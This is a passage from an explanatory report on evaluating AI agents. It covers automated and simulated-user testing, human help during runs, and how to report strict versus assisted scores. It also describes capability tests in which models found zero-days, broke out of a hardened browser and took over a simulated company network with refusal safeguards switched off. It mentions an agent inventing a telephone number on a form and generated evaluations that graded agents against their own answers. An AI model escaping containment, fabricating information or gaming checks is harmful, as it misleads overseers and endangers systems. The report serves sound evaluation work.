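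| Only the automated tester covered it | Unsafe requests (5.8/10); vague references (8.2/10); nonsensical input (8.7/10); changes of topic (8.7/10); contradictory demands (8.9/10) | Contradictory demands (3.5/10); overconfidence (5.6/10); harmful content (7.4/10); drifting off topic (7.4/10) |

Komoravolu and Mrini conclude that their system finds more diverse and severe failures than the experts did. The scores support only part of this. On the travel planner, four of the five categories that only the software tested have scores above 8, so the agent mostly passed those tests. The software's clearest finding was that the article writer handles contradictory demands badly. The scores for overconfidence and unsafe requests also point to real weaknesses. None of the ten people reported any of these problems, probably because each followed their own ideas about what to try.

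The software never flagged tone as a problem, although half of the people complained about the travel planner's tone. It also gave the planner a fairly good 7.2 for keeping track of context, although people mentioned problems with this more than any other. Komoravolu and Mrini acknowledge that when similar models write the tests, answer them and grade the answers, the results may favour failures that models readily detect over those that bother users. They suggest using the software for fast, repeated tests and having people judge tone and style.

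The human part of the evaluation could need far fewer than ten people. If three of the ten had tested the travel planner, there would have been a 92% chance that at least one reported its tone. For the article writer, where only three people mentioned tone, the chance would have been 71%.

### Can software build the evaluation too?

*An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* tested whether coding assistants can write an evaluation from an agent's code and transcripts. Its system, EvalAgent, gives a coding assistant written instructions, code templates and up-to-date documentation. Across 40 requests, two for each of 20 agents, the share of evaluations that worked on the first run rose from 17.5% to 65%. Without the added material, EvalAgent's rate dropped to 30%.

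Some of the failures would have looked like real results. Some evaluations ran on invented data, and others used the agent's own answers as the answer key, so they gave the same score however well the agent did. Assistants without the added material also tended to plan a sensible rubric and then write code that only counted keywords, so anyone who read only the plan would have approved the evaluation.

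An evaluation can work in this sense and still be wrong, because the measure requires meaningful output but does not compare the verdicts with human ones. Three experts preferred EvalAgent's evaluations to those of a simpler system in 79.5% of comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the same overall winner as most of the experts in 39 of 40 cases. A judge that always chose EvalAgent would also have done well, so this agreement is limited evidence that the model judges as the experts do. The model agreed with the experts on which plan was better only half the time.

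*One-Eval* has an easier task because it chooses from existing benchmarks for language models instead of writing new tests for agents. It set up 85 of 100 requested evaluations correctly without manual correction, but it still includes points where a person can approve or change the plan, because a poor choice of benchmark can invalidate the results. In the paper's example, a user asked about general knowledge and "some light reasoning", and the plan included MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Even if that benchmark runs correctly, only the user can say whether it tests what they meant by light reasoning.

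### How much people still have to do

People still have to decide, once per benchmark, what counts as a fault, which actions to forbid and how good the work must be to pass. Software can draft these rules, but the keyword counters and the self-marking tests show that somebody should also read the code that applies them.

Evaluators also have to measure how well the grader works. To estimate a catch rate of about 80% to within 10 percentage points, they need roughly 60 known faults. If 2% of transcripts are faulty, finding 60 naturally occurring faults would mean reading about 3,000 transcripts. Planting faults, as Huang and colleagues did, takes much less time, but it may overstate the catch rate if planted faults are easier to spot. The test also has to include transcripts without faults, because otherwise a grader that flags everything would get a perfect score.

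After the runs, people need to read the flagged transcripts and a random sample of the rest. In the example with 1,000 transcripts, that means 65 flagged transcripts and 300 sampled ones. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 61 hours, compared with 167 hours for the whole set. The time saved grows with the size of the benchmark, because the sample size depends on how low a fault rate the evaluator wants to establish and hardly at all on the number of runs.

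| Random transcripts read, with no faults found | Fault rate is probably below | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |

A random sample of 300 runs would be enough to set the 1% limit, even for HAL's 21,730 runs. Work that only experts can judge needs more human time. In First Proof, for example, two or three referees graded every solution.

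The limits in the table hold only if the reader notices every fault. If the reader notices only 39%, as the programmers did with silent faults, the limit after 300 seemingly clean transcripts is about 2.6% instead of 1%. A second reader or a list of specific things to look for may therefore help more than another hundred transcripts.

Checking a random sample of runs is also not enough to prevent faults that must not happen even once. If agents could send false information to a real company in 1% of HAL's runs, or 217 runs, the evaluator would need a rule that blocks the action or a person who approves it first.

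## What does an unattended score say about agents that work with people?

Many people who use an agent approve its actions in advance, answer its questions, correct its mistakes and tell it to stop. An unattended test includes none of this, so how well its score applies to ordinary use depends on how often people step in and how much difference they make.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

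*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. Only 59.4% of the code the agents wrote remained in the users' finished changes. These programmers are early adopters, and a language model labelled the pushback, so the rates may differ elsewhere. Even so, an agent that receives objections in nearly half its turns works under very different conditions from one that gets a single bug report and no feedback.

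Manual approval is becoming less common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review each action by default on several paid plans. This brings ordinary use closer to an unattended run, although users still explain what they want and change their minds along the way.

### How to build a simulated user

Evaluators usually have a language model, called a simulated user, play the person the agent must talk to. Such a run is still unattended because no human takes part.

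*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the basic design for customer service. A model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop allows only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. She is also in debt, sad and "very brief". The model playing Mei sees the conversation but not the agent's tool calls. When it has no more requests, it outputs a stop marker that ends the run. The grader compares the shop's database with the one correct result. The agent passes if it returned the bottle, changed nothing else, and gave both amounts.

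The instruction has to specify every choice that could affect the database. If it left out the payment method, Mei might name a different card in each run, and an agent that did everything right would sometimes fail. Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked the ones that the agent rarely or never passed. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that in the successor, τ²-bench, the simulated user can also operate tools. This suits technical support, where the customer does part of the work.

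*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated user for much longer work. Twenty experts wrote 138 tasks in 32 scenarios, which cover games, websites, back-end systems, general coding, research and tool use. In one scenario, the agent builds the board game Gomoku over five tasks, from a static board to saved games and stress tests. A scenario averages about 90 tool calls and a million tokens. The agent needs 60% of the marks to pass a task. Claude Sonnet 4 plays the user, and if the agent falls short, it lists the criteria the agent failed and explains why. The agent then tries again.

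GPT-5.2 had the highest average score, 56.5%. Proprietary models averaged 48.4% and open ones 32.1%. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results also show that agents differ in how they use feedback.

| Model | Pass rate with a limit of one round | With a limit of two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.1% | 37.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.9% | 40.6% |
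| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.4% | 9.4% |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini had the same score after one round, so that score could not have predicted that GPT-5.2 would gain so much more from the second. Claude also overtook Gemini, but by only one of the 32 scenarios.

AgencyBench's simulated user knows the marking scheme. Li and colleagues had experts write their own explanations of failed criteria, and other experts rated the simulated user's feedback 4.69 out of 5 for consistency with those explanations. The feedback was therefore accurate, but a real client has no list of criteria and may not notice what is missing. AgencyBench measures how well an agent fixes a complete list of defects, which is more like working from a tester's report than working with a client.

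### The same tasks with a user added

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same 75 coding tasks in two ways. In one version, the agent received all the requirements at the start and worked alone. In the other, a simulated user began with a vague request, inspected the agent's files after each message and added requirements one at a time. The same checks graded both versions.

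| Model | Alone, with full requirements | With a simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

The same two models scored highest with and without a user, but their lead was smaller with one. Opus led Sonnet by 29 points when they worked alone and by 8 with a user. Sonnet rose from last place to third with a user, although the bottom three are close enough that this could be luck.

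About a third of the failure labels were for requirements the user had stated earlier and the agent had forgotten. An agent that has the whole specification in one prompt is less likely to fail this way. Another 12% or so were for requirements the simulated user never mentioned, so the test itself caused part of the drop. The user's manner mattered less. In a separate comparison, Opus scored 22.7% with the demanding user and 29.3% with a plainer one that gave requirements when asked, which is still far below 50.7%.

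Two agents can finish the same work and demand very different amounts of effort from the user. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SWE-Together*, using a simulated user and 109 tasks rebuilt from real coding sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 63% of its runs and needed 1.38 corrections per task, with a gentle nudge counted as a fifth of a correction. MiniMax-2.7 passed 40% and needed 2.17. Across seven models, the correlation between pass rate and corrections was −0.92, so agents that passed more often generally needed fewer corrections. But these pass rates come from runs with the simulated user, so they do not show whether a ranking from unattended runs would have predicted the number of corrections.

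### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulated users, using the same agent throughout. The agent passed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulated users, and passed 77.8% with the most favourable one.

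The simulated customers were too cooperative and volunteered too much information. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a person would just mention a return and a first name, so the agent has less to find out from the simulated customer. Simulated customers were also less likely than people to blame the agent when something went wrong.

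This is hard to correct. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues wrote a prompt based on these findings and tried it on 50 tasks, the simulated user's overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale. Four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people also did badly. The agent's pass rate was lower with these models than with real people, probably because the models followed the task instructions poorly.

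People also disagreed with the grader. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the database check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Faulty tasks in τ-bench may explain some of the failed conversations that people judged successful. In others, the customer may have been unable to see that the agent had made the wrong change.

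A simulated user's accuracy depends on which people it stands in for. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. GPT-4o had passed the easiest in all five runs with a simulated user and the hardest in none. This spread set the average success rate with a simulated user at 50% by design. With people in the United States it was 45.2%, which combines 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated rate, and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, well below it. Among people over 55, the two figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second comes from only 22 people.

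Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users understate performance on the hardest tasks, since the agent scored 0% on those tasks with simulated users but 30.8% with people. Chance probably accounts for part of that gap. An agent with a 20% chance of passing a task fails it five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the tasks scored at 0% had a true success rate above zero. A separate test avoids this problem by using all 115 retail tasks. The same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

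If simulated users inflated every agent's score equally, they would still rank agents correctly. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked the rankings for nine agents that help people make things such as apps, games and designs. They compared a ranking based on real users' reactions with rankings from six simulated users. The closest match had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. This means that, of the 36 possible pairs of agents, 30 were in the same order in both rankings and six were reversed. The simulated user with the best overall marks for realism and usefulness had a correlation of only 0.44, or about ten reversed pairs.

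Two examples show how a ranking can go wrong. One task was to create a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent made the image files and another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results "perfect". In another session, the real user had complained that a program was not updating, but the simulated user told the agent which line of code was wrong. Finding that line was part of the work the test was supposed to measure.

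Convincing dialogue does not rule out such errors. When four annotators compared real and simulated users from SWE-Together, they mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet that simulated user cannot interrupt an agent mid-turn, as real users do. Agreement between simulated users does not rule out errors either. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests emotional support, two simulated users each favoured its own model. Their rankings of the other models correlated at 0.93 with each other, but at only 0.82 and 0.70 with human rankings.

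### Is asking for help a failure?

An agent in a strictly unattended test may score higher by guessing than by asking, like the agent that invented a telephone number for Apple's form. Suppose a request has two possible meanings and the agent has a 50% chance of guessing the right one. If a pass is worth one point and there is no simulated user to answer questions, guessing scores half a point on average, while stopping to ask scores zero. A developer who tunes an agent on such tests teaches it to guess. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage of a 50% guess, but asking would still score zero.

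Even when an agent can ask questions, a grader that checks only the result can pass an agent that acted before the user's request was clear. *EgoUseBench* (2026) tests agents that choose items on websites for a user, partly from images of what the user sees. On 28 tasks with ambiguous requests, four models passed 78 of 112 runs. In 69 of those 78, the agent chose while at least two readings of the request were still possible. It had received a clarifying answer in only three.

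In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) made guessing much less useful. They took 300 coding and database tasks and created three to five gaps in each by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague supplies a missing fact only if the question is about that gap. Without this colleague, the models used to check the tasks passed at most 5% of them.

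The benchmark scores the questions as well as the result. Precision is the share of questions that were relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that the agent asked about. The two combine into

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An agent that asks 50 questions to cover four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent therefore cannot score well by asking about everything.

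The table shows the share of tasks that each model passed at least once in three tries.

| Model | Database tasks, all information given | Database tasks, must ask | Coding tasks, all information given | Coding tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

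GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had identical scores when they were given all the information. When they had to ask for information, GPT-5.4 passed more than three times as many database tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex. A conventional benchmark gives agents everything they need, so it would not have shown this difference.

The pass rates understate how well the agents ask questions, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. Recall is a fairer measure. On the database tasks, it ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may ask better questions. Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model with a reward based on Ask-F1. The trained model asked better questions and passed more tasks, and the gains carried over between coding and database work.

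Usage data can't establish how well agents judge when to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for it more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. To tell whether a question was needed, an evaluator has to know what information was missing. Trinh and colleagues knew because they had removed it themselves.

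### Scoring the person and the agent together

Another option is to test people and agents as teams. *UpBench* (2025) describes a 2025 proposal by Haupt and Brynjolfsson for such tests, which they call "centaur evaluations". They want evaluators to move from testing agents alone to testing people and AI systems on tasks they solve together, so that a test can measure how much the AI adds to what a person can do.

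*CentaurEval* (2025) reports such an experiment with programming tasks in three professions.

| Profession | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineers | 20.0% | 0.0% | 30.0% |
| Machine-learning engineers | 20.0% | 1.3% | 33.3% |
| Data scientists | 16.7% | 0.7% | 30.0% |

The teams' success rate was higher than the sum of the person's and the AI's separate success rates, which was at most 21.3% for machine-learning engineers. The teams must therefore have solved some tasks that neither would have solved alone. Anyone who saw only the AI's own score would have concluded that it was useless for this work. The experiment shows that unaided and assisted performance can differ widely, but it doesn't show how often they do on ordinary work, because the researchers designed the tasks so that AI alone would nearly always fail.

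The main objection to testing agents with real users is cost. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues point out that recruiting users for every evaluation is expensive and makes comparisons hard to repeat. In *CentaurEval*, the AI alone took about four minutes per attempt, and a person with AI took about 43. An evaluator needs about 350 attempts per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between teams that succeed 30% of the time and teams that succeed 40% of the time. At 43 minutes per attempt, that is roughly 250 hours of skilled work for each agent, which the evaluator has to repeat whenever a company releases a new model.

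Comparisons are also difficult because a more skilled helper can raise the weaker agent's score above the stronger one's. Randomly assigning people to agents evens out average skill, but only with large groups. The same person can't try both agents on one task, because they would already know the solution the second time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges that such evaluations are difficult but considers the difficulties surmountable, and argues that the need for AI that works with people outweighs them. A company choosing between two products for thousands of employees could reasonably pay for a study that takes 250 hours per agent, but the same study would be too expensive for a leaderboard that covers dozens of models.

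Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a cheaper combination. Evaluators would compare agents broadly with simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every field and includes both easy and hard cases. They would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions held. The smaller set would also show how far to trust the simulated score itself. In their τ-bench study, the agent failed in 22% of conversations with the most favourable simulated user, but in 36% with people.

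## When should people be allowed to help, and how should it be reported?

Users help an agent because they want the work done. An evaluator may instead help to find out what the agent could do if a login screen or a crashed program were not in its way. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the App Store test, argue that some evaluations should allow such help.

### A few long tasks, studied closely

An "open-world evaluation" is a test in which an agent attempts one or a few long, realistic tasks and researchers judge it mainly by studying its log. Such a test typically has five features. The agent works in a real setting with live users or services, the work would take a person days or weeks, and there are few enough tasks to examine each one closely. People may help with incidental obstacles, and researchers do not base the result on a single average. None of these features is essential.

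An experiment at Anthropic shows what such tests can reveal and how people can misread them. Nicholas Carlini had a team of Claude agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and passed 99% of a demanding set of standard tests. But the first issue in its public bug tracker was titled "Hello world does not compile", referring to the simplest program beginners write.

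Enthusiasts emphasized that the agents did months of expert work in days, while criticsemphasized that the compiler was far below professional standards. Kapoor and colleagues think the two sides disagreed partly because the experiment's purpose was unclear. The experiment was strong evidence that agents can work productively for two weeks on a well-specified task, but weak evidence that they can produce software fit for general use.

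Benchmarks are poorly suited to long, expensive tasks. Nobody can afford to repeat a $20,000 task hundreds of times, and developers can train models on any task specified precisely enough for software to grade. A person can clear a CAPTCHA in seconds during one long run, but doing this across hundreds of tasks every time a company releases a model is impractical.

People don't always help when they are allowed to. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed ten open-world evaluations, and in at least five of them people only set the agent up. In another, an engineer and an agent worked together for about a week to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites. That project shows what the pair could do, but not what the agent could have done alone.

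### Average and best performance

Most benchmark scores measure average performance, or how often an agent succeeds. Open-world evaluations aim to measure best performance, or what an agent can achieve with enough money, enough attempts and some help with incidental failures. An agent that succeeds in 5% of its attempts gets a low benchmark score, but it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 independent attempts. One success may be enough for an attacker who can easily tell whether a break-in worked.

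*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, shows the same contrast. OpenAI's model attempted challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. It left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none in the top category. It also found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers), some of them in widely used programs. Those discoveries matter more than the low pass rate to someone deciding how urgently to fix software.

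Kapoor and colleagues describe best performance as the "upper bound" of what agents can do, but a successful run gives only a lower bound on it, because another team with a better scaffold or a larger budget might do better. A single success is also weak evidence that the next attempt will succeed. Kapoor and colleagues therefore suggest reporting the success rate per dollar, or the chance of at least one success in many tries, where evaluators can afford to measure it.

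They concede other limits too. With only one or two runs, luck can affect the result more than the choice of agent does, so open-world evaluations cannot rank models. The evaluations are hard to repeat because websites change, and a later agent may find a published account of the earlier test. Judging the work takes experts and a lot of time. When people may help, it is hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work, so a headline can exaggerate the agent's independence.

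These drawbacks are serious for a company choosing between two products, but they matter less to someone who needs to know whether any agent can yet do a certain task. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple about their result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit apps in large numbers. A spammer could approve a login by hand as easily as the researchers did, so scoring the run as a failure at the login dialog would have falsely reassured Apple.

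### Safety thresholds that mention human intervention

Best performance matters most when the ability in question is dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which abilities require extra safeguards. Its highest level is "Critical", and a model reaches that level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit zero-days "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
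- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

The framework's Critical level for biology also has two conditions, only one of which concerns what a model can do alone. That condition is that the model, connected to the right equipment, could make a dangerous biological agent from start to finish without human intervention. The other is that it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. The next level down, High, covers models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. An unattended test can't measure how much a model helps experts or novices, because the danger comes from what a person does with the model.

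An example protocol from METR (2024) also focuses on independence. It covers systems that can do serious harm "without humans being the bottleneck", including systems that hire or manipulate people. Under this definition, an agent that pays a freelancer to solve a CAPTCHA is still acting on its own, so an evaluator who solves the CAPTCHA may only be providing help that the agent could have bought.

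On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the threshold. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and from expert-led assessments, in which the model broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

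The September announcement repeats the official wording but also paraphrases it as "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser standard. An expert who steps in twice during a long attack has intervened without guiding each step. The announcement does not describe what the experts did while the model worked, so readers cannot tell which standard those assessments met. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI is preparing a new version of the framework, so the official wording may change.

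### Why a pass counts for more than a fail

If a threshold concerns what a model can do without human intervention, an unattended success is direct evidence that the model has reached it. For example, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network without human help in all 12 of its runs. The network, Zero Energy, has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. If the true success rate were below 78%, 12 straight successes would happen less than 5% of the time.

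Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that a typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a typical cost of $429. Any unfinished runs would also count under the strict rule for unattended runs, so GPT-6 Astra's strict score may be lower.

AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's judgment that both models are at the Critical level. The results are mainly evidence about the second condition, because one simulated network cannot show that a model can break into many real critical systems. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work. This was appropriate for measuring capability, but the results therefore don't show what a member of the public could do with the released model.

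Two other details weaken the evidence somewhat. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The error came before launch, so nobody broke the rule against intervention, but the model still had help. If all 12 successful runs had the head start, they do not show how much it mattered. To find out, AISI would have to correct the error and run the test again.

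A failure is much weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold, because a determined user can improve the scaffold, spend more or clear an obstacle by hand. OpenAI therefore treats any single attempt to measure a model's abilities as a lower bound. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI test about attacking industrial control systems. AISI pointed out that this did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

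AISI later reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows how quickly a reassuring result can go out of date, even if the model's name stays the same. Further training may have made the difference, so the result does not prove that the first version could have completed it.

An agent can also fail because its token budget is too small. AISI and Irregular found that recent models make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical cybersecurity tests allow. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. By that estimate, an agent limited to 100 million tokens, as in AISI's April tests, would run out long before it finished a task that takes an expert a week.

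METR builds this caution into its protocol in two ways. It gives the agent a computing budget of at least twice what it would cost to have a person do the task. And if the confidence interval around the agent's score includes the danger threshold, the evaluator must either run more tests or treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Without this rule, a developer would benefit from a small or careless test.

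### Which failures should an evaluator fix?

METR's guidelines on spurious failures divide agent failures into three groups. A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the end of the instructions, or the agent may stop to wait for a confirmation that will not come. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The third group is trade-offs, where a fix for one task could hurt performance on another. For example, an agent that runs out of budget because it checks every step so carefully might do better if told to hurry, but it would then make more mistakes on other tasks.

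Evaluators should fix spurious failures even during the final test, because anyone who stole the model would soon fix them too. They should try to overcome real failures on practice tasks, but should not fix any that still occur during the final test. For trade-offs, they can choose either approach.

Hints can be judged by how many tasks they would help with. If a hint would help on almost every task, such as a description of how the tools work, the agent lacked general information that any user could put in the prompt. If it helps on only one task, such as the name of the file with the bug, the agent failed to work something out for itself, and a pass after that hint should not count as the agent's own.

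Evaluators cannot always reliably separate real failures from spurious ones. METR warns that they will overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious, and may underestimate it if they treat spurious failures as real. When the evaluation tests for a danger threshold, overestimating the model could lead to unnecessary safeguards, while underestimating it could lead to a release without necessary ones. This is a reason to lean towards fixing doubtful cases. It does not apply to product comparisons, where a company that fixes doubtful cases only for its own agent gains an unfair advantage.

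### Five kinds of help

To judge an assisted pass, a reader needs to know what the person supplied.

| Kind of help | Example | What a pass then shows |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Approve a two-factor login | The agent can do the task once someone lets it in |
| Repair | Restart a server that went down | The agent can do the task when the equipment works |
| Time or money | Allow another 24 hours | The agent can do the task with the larger budget |
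| Information | Name the file that holds the bug | The agent can do the task if someone supplies that fact |
| Judgment | Tell the agent to abandon a poor approach | The person and the agent can do the task together |

When people give an agent access, make repairs, or allow it more time or money, they usually leave the work to the agent. When they give it information or make judgments for it, they do part of the work themselves. But whether help is incidental depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, approving a login does not affect a test of whether an agent can get through Apple's paperwork, but in a hacking test, getting past a login may be the whole task.

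Anthropic's experiment with the video game *Pokémon Red* is another example. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was stuck in a cave called Mt. Moon for nearly 80 hours. Someone could have moved it out of the cave and learned more from the rest of the game if the aim had been to test how well it fights battles, but in a test of whether it could find its way around, the time it spent stuck was the result. An evaluator therefore has to say what the test measures before deciding which obstacles people may remove.

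### Hard cases

Crashes, like the one in the App Store test, are often hard to classify. A crash in OpenClaw is a failure of Claude and OpenClaw together, which is what a user would be running, but it isn't evidence that Claude itself can't publish an app.

The model may also have caused the crash, for instance by opening dozens of browser windows. An evaluator can check by leaving the scaffold running with no task, and by restoring the last saved state several times to see whether the crash recurs. The model contributed if the scaffold crashes only after the model opens the windows, but not if it also crashes while idle. If the evidence remains unclear, the evaluator should report two scores, one that counts the crash as the model's failure and one that doesn't.

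A reminder can be a hint even if it contains nothing new. The suggestion to reuse the App Store credentials showed the agent that the answer was somewhere in its own files. Keeping track of what its files contain is part of working alone for ten days, so the researchers were right to count this intervention against the agent.

An approval counts as judgment if the person checks the agent's work, for example by reading a form and being ready to stop a false telephone number. If they click "approve" automatically, they are only giving the agent access. Both approvals look the same in a log, so the evaluator should record whether the person reviewed anything and what would have made them refuse.

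How to handle refusals depends on the purpose of the test. METR's guidelines treat a model's refusal to do a hacking task on safety grounds as spurious, and OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses. Both want to know what the model could do if someone misused it. But for a company that wants to buy the ordinary version for its security team, a refusal is a real limit, and testing a version without refusals would make the product look more useful than it is.

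### Three scores from forty tasks

Suppose an agent attempts 40 office tasks and passes 18 without help. Evaluators find an incidental obstacle in nine of the 22 failed runs. They remove it and let the agent continue, and six of the nine pass. They then give a substantive hint on ten of the 16 tasks it still has not passed, and four more pass.

| Conditions | Tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 18 of 40 | 45% |
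| Obstacles removed | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Obstacles removed and hints given | 28 of 40 | 70% |

The evaluators should publish all three scores. The strict score, 45%, matters to anyone who plans to leave the agent running overnight. The 60% is a better guide for an office where someone can deal with a login or restart a server. The 70% measures the agent and these particular helpers together, and more skilled helpers might have raised it to 80%.

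For a safety decision, the 60% is usually more relevant than the 45%, because a malicious user could remove the same obstacles. The four passes after hints suggest that a slightly better model or scaffold might do those tasks alone, though they do not show that this agent can. If the danger threshold were a 50% pass rate, even the strict score of 45% would not put the agent safely below it, because with only 40 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 31% to 60%. METR's rule would then require either testing further or assuming that the agent had crossed the threshold.

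A dated list of interventions lets readers check how the evaluators arrived at the scores. This example shows five of the 19 entries.

| Date and time | Task | What stopped the agent | What the person did | Kind of help | Minutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:14 | 7 | A login required a code sent by phone | Entered the code | Access | 2 | Passed |
| 3 March, 15:40 | 12 | The file server went down | Restarted the server | Repair | 6 | Failed |
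| 4 March, 09:05 | 19 | The agent was editing the wrong file | Named the right file | Information | 12 | Passed |
| 4 March, 11:30 | 23 | The agent kept repeating a failed method | Suggested another method | Judgment | 20 | Failed |
| 5 March, 14:22 | 31 | The scaffold crashed, cause unclear | Restarted the scaffold | Repair | 3 | Passed |

The list has to include help that did not work. Removing obstacles led to a pass six times out of nine, and hints did so four times out of ten. If the list showed only those ten successes, readers might conclude that such help always works.

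It also lets readers who disagree with the evaluators recalculate the score. If they think the agent caused the crash in task 31, they can count that task as a failure and get 23 out of 40, or 57.5%, instead of 60%.

Three rules keep the scores separate. Once anyone helps with a task, it counts as a fail in the strict score, even if the agent goes on to complete it. A task that needed both a repair and a hint can count only towards the 70%. If evaluators restart a task instead of letting the agent continue, they have to allow for passes that come from luck on the second try.

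### What existing guidance asks for

Kapoor and colleagues make six recommendations for open-world evaluations:

1. State which ability the test measures and what a success would show.
2. Allow help with incidental obstacles, and record when, why and how people gave it.
3. Analyse the agent's logs and publish them.
4. Have software watch for problems while the agent works.
5. Carry out practice runs first.
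6. Report the cost.

Almost every evaluation in the survey lacked a clear statement of what it measured, a record of interventions, public logs, or a report of cost alongside results, which suggests that these are needed.

The second recommendation does not explicitly call for separate scores. In a study of one task, a list of interventions is enough, because readers can read each one. With 40 tasks, most readers will see only the headline score, so the strict score needs to appear next to the assisted one.

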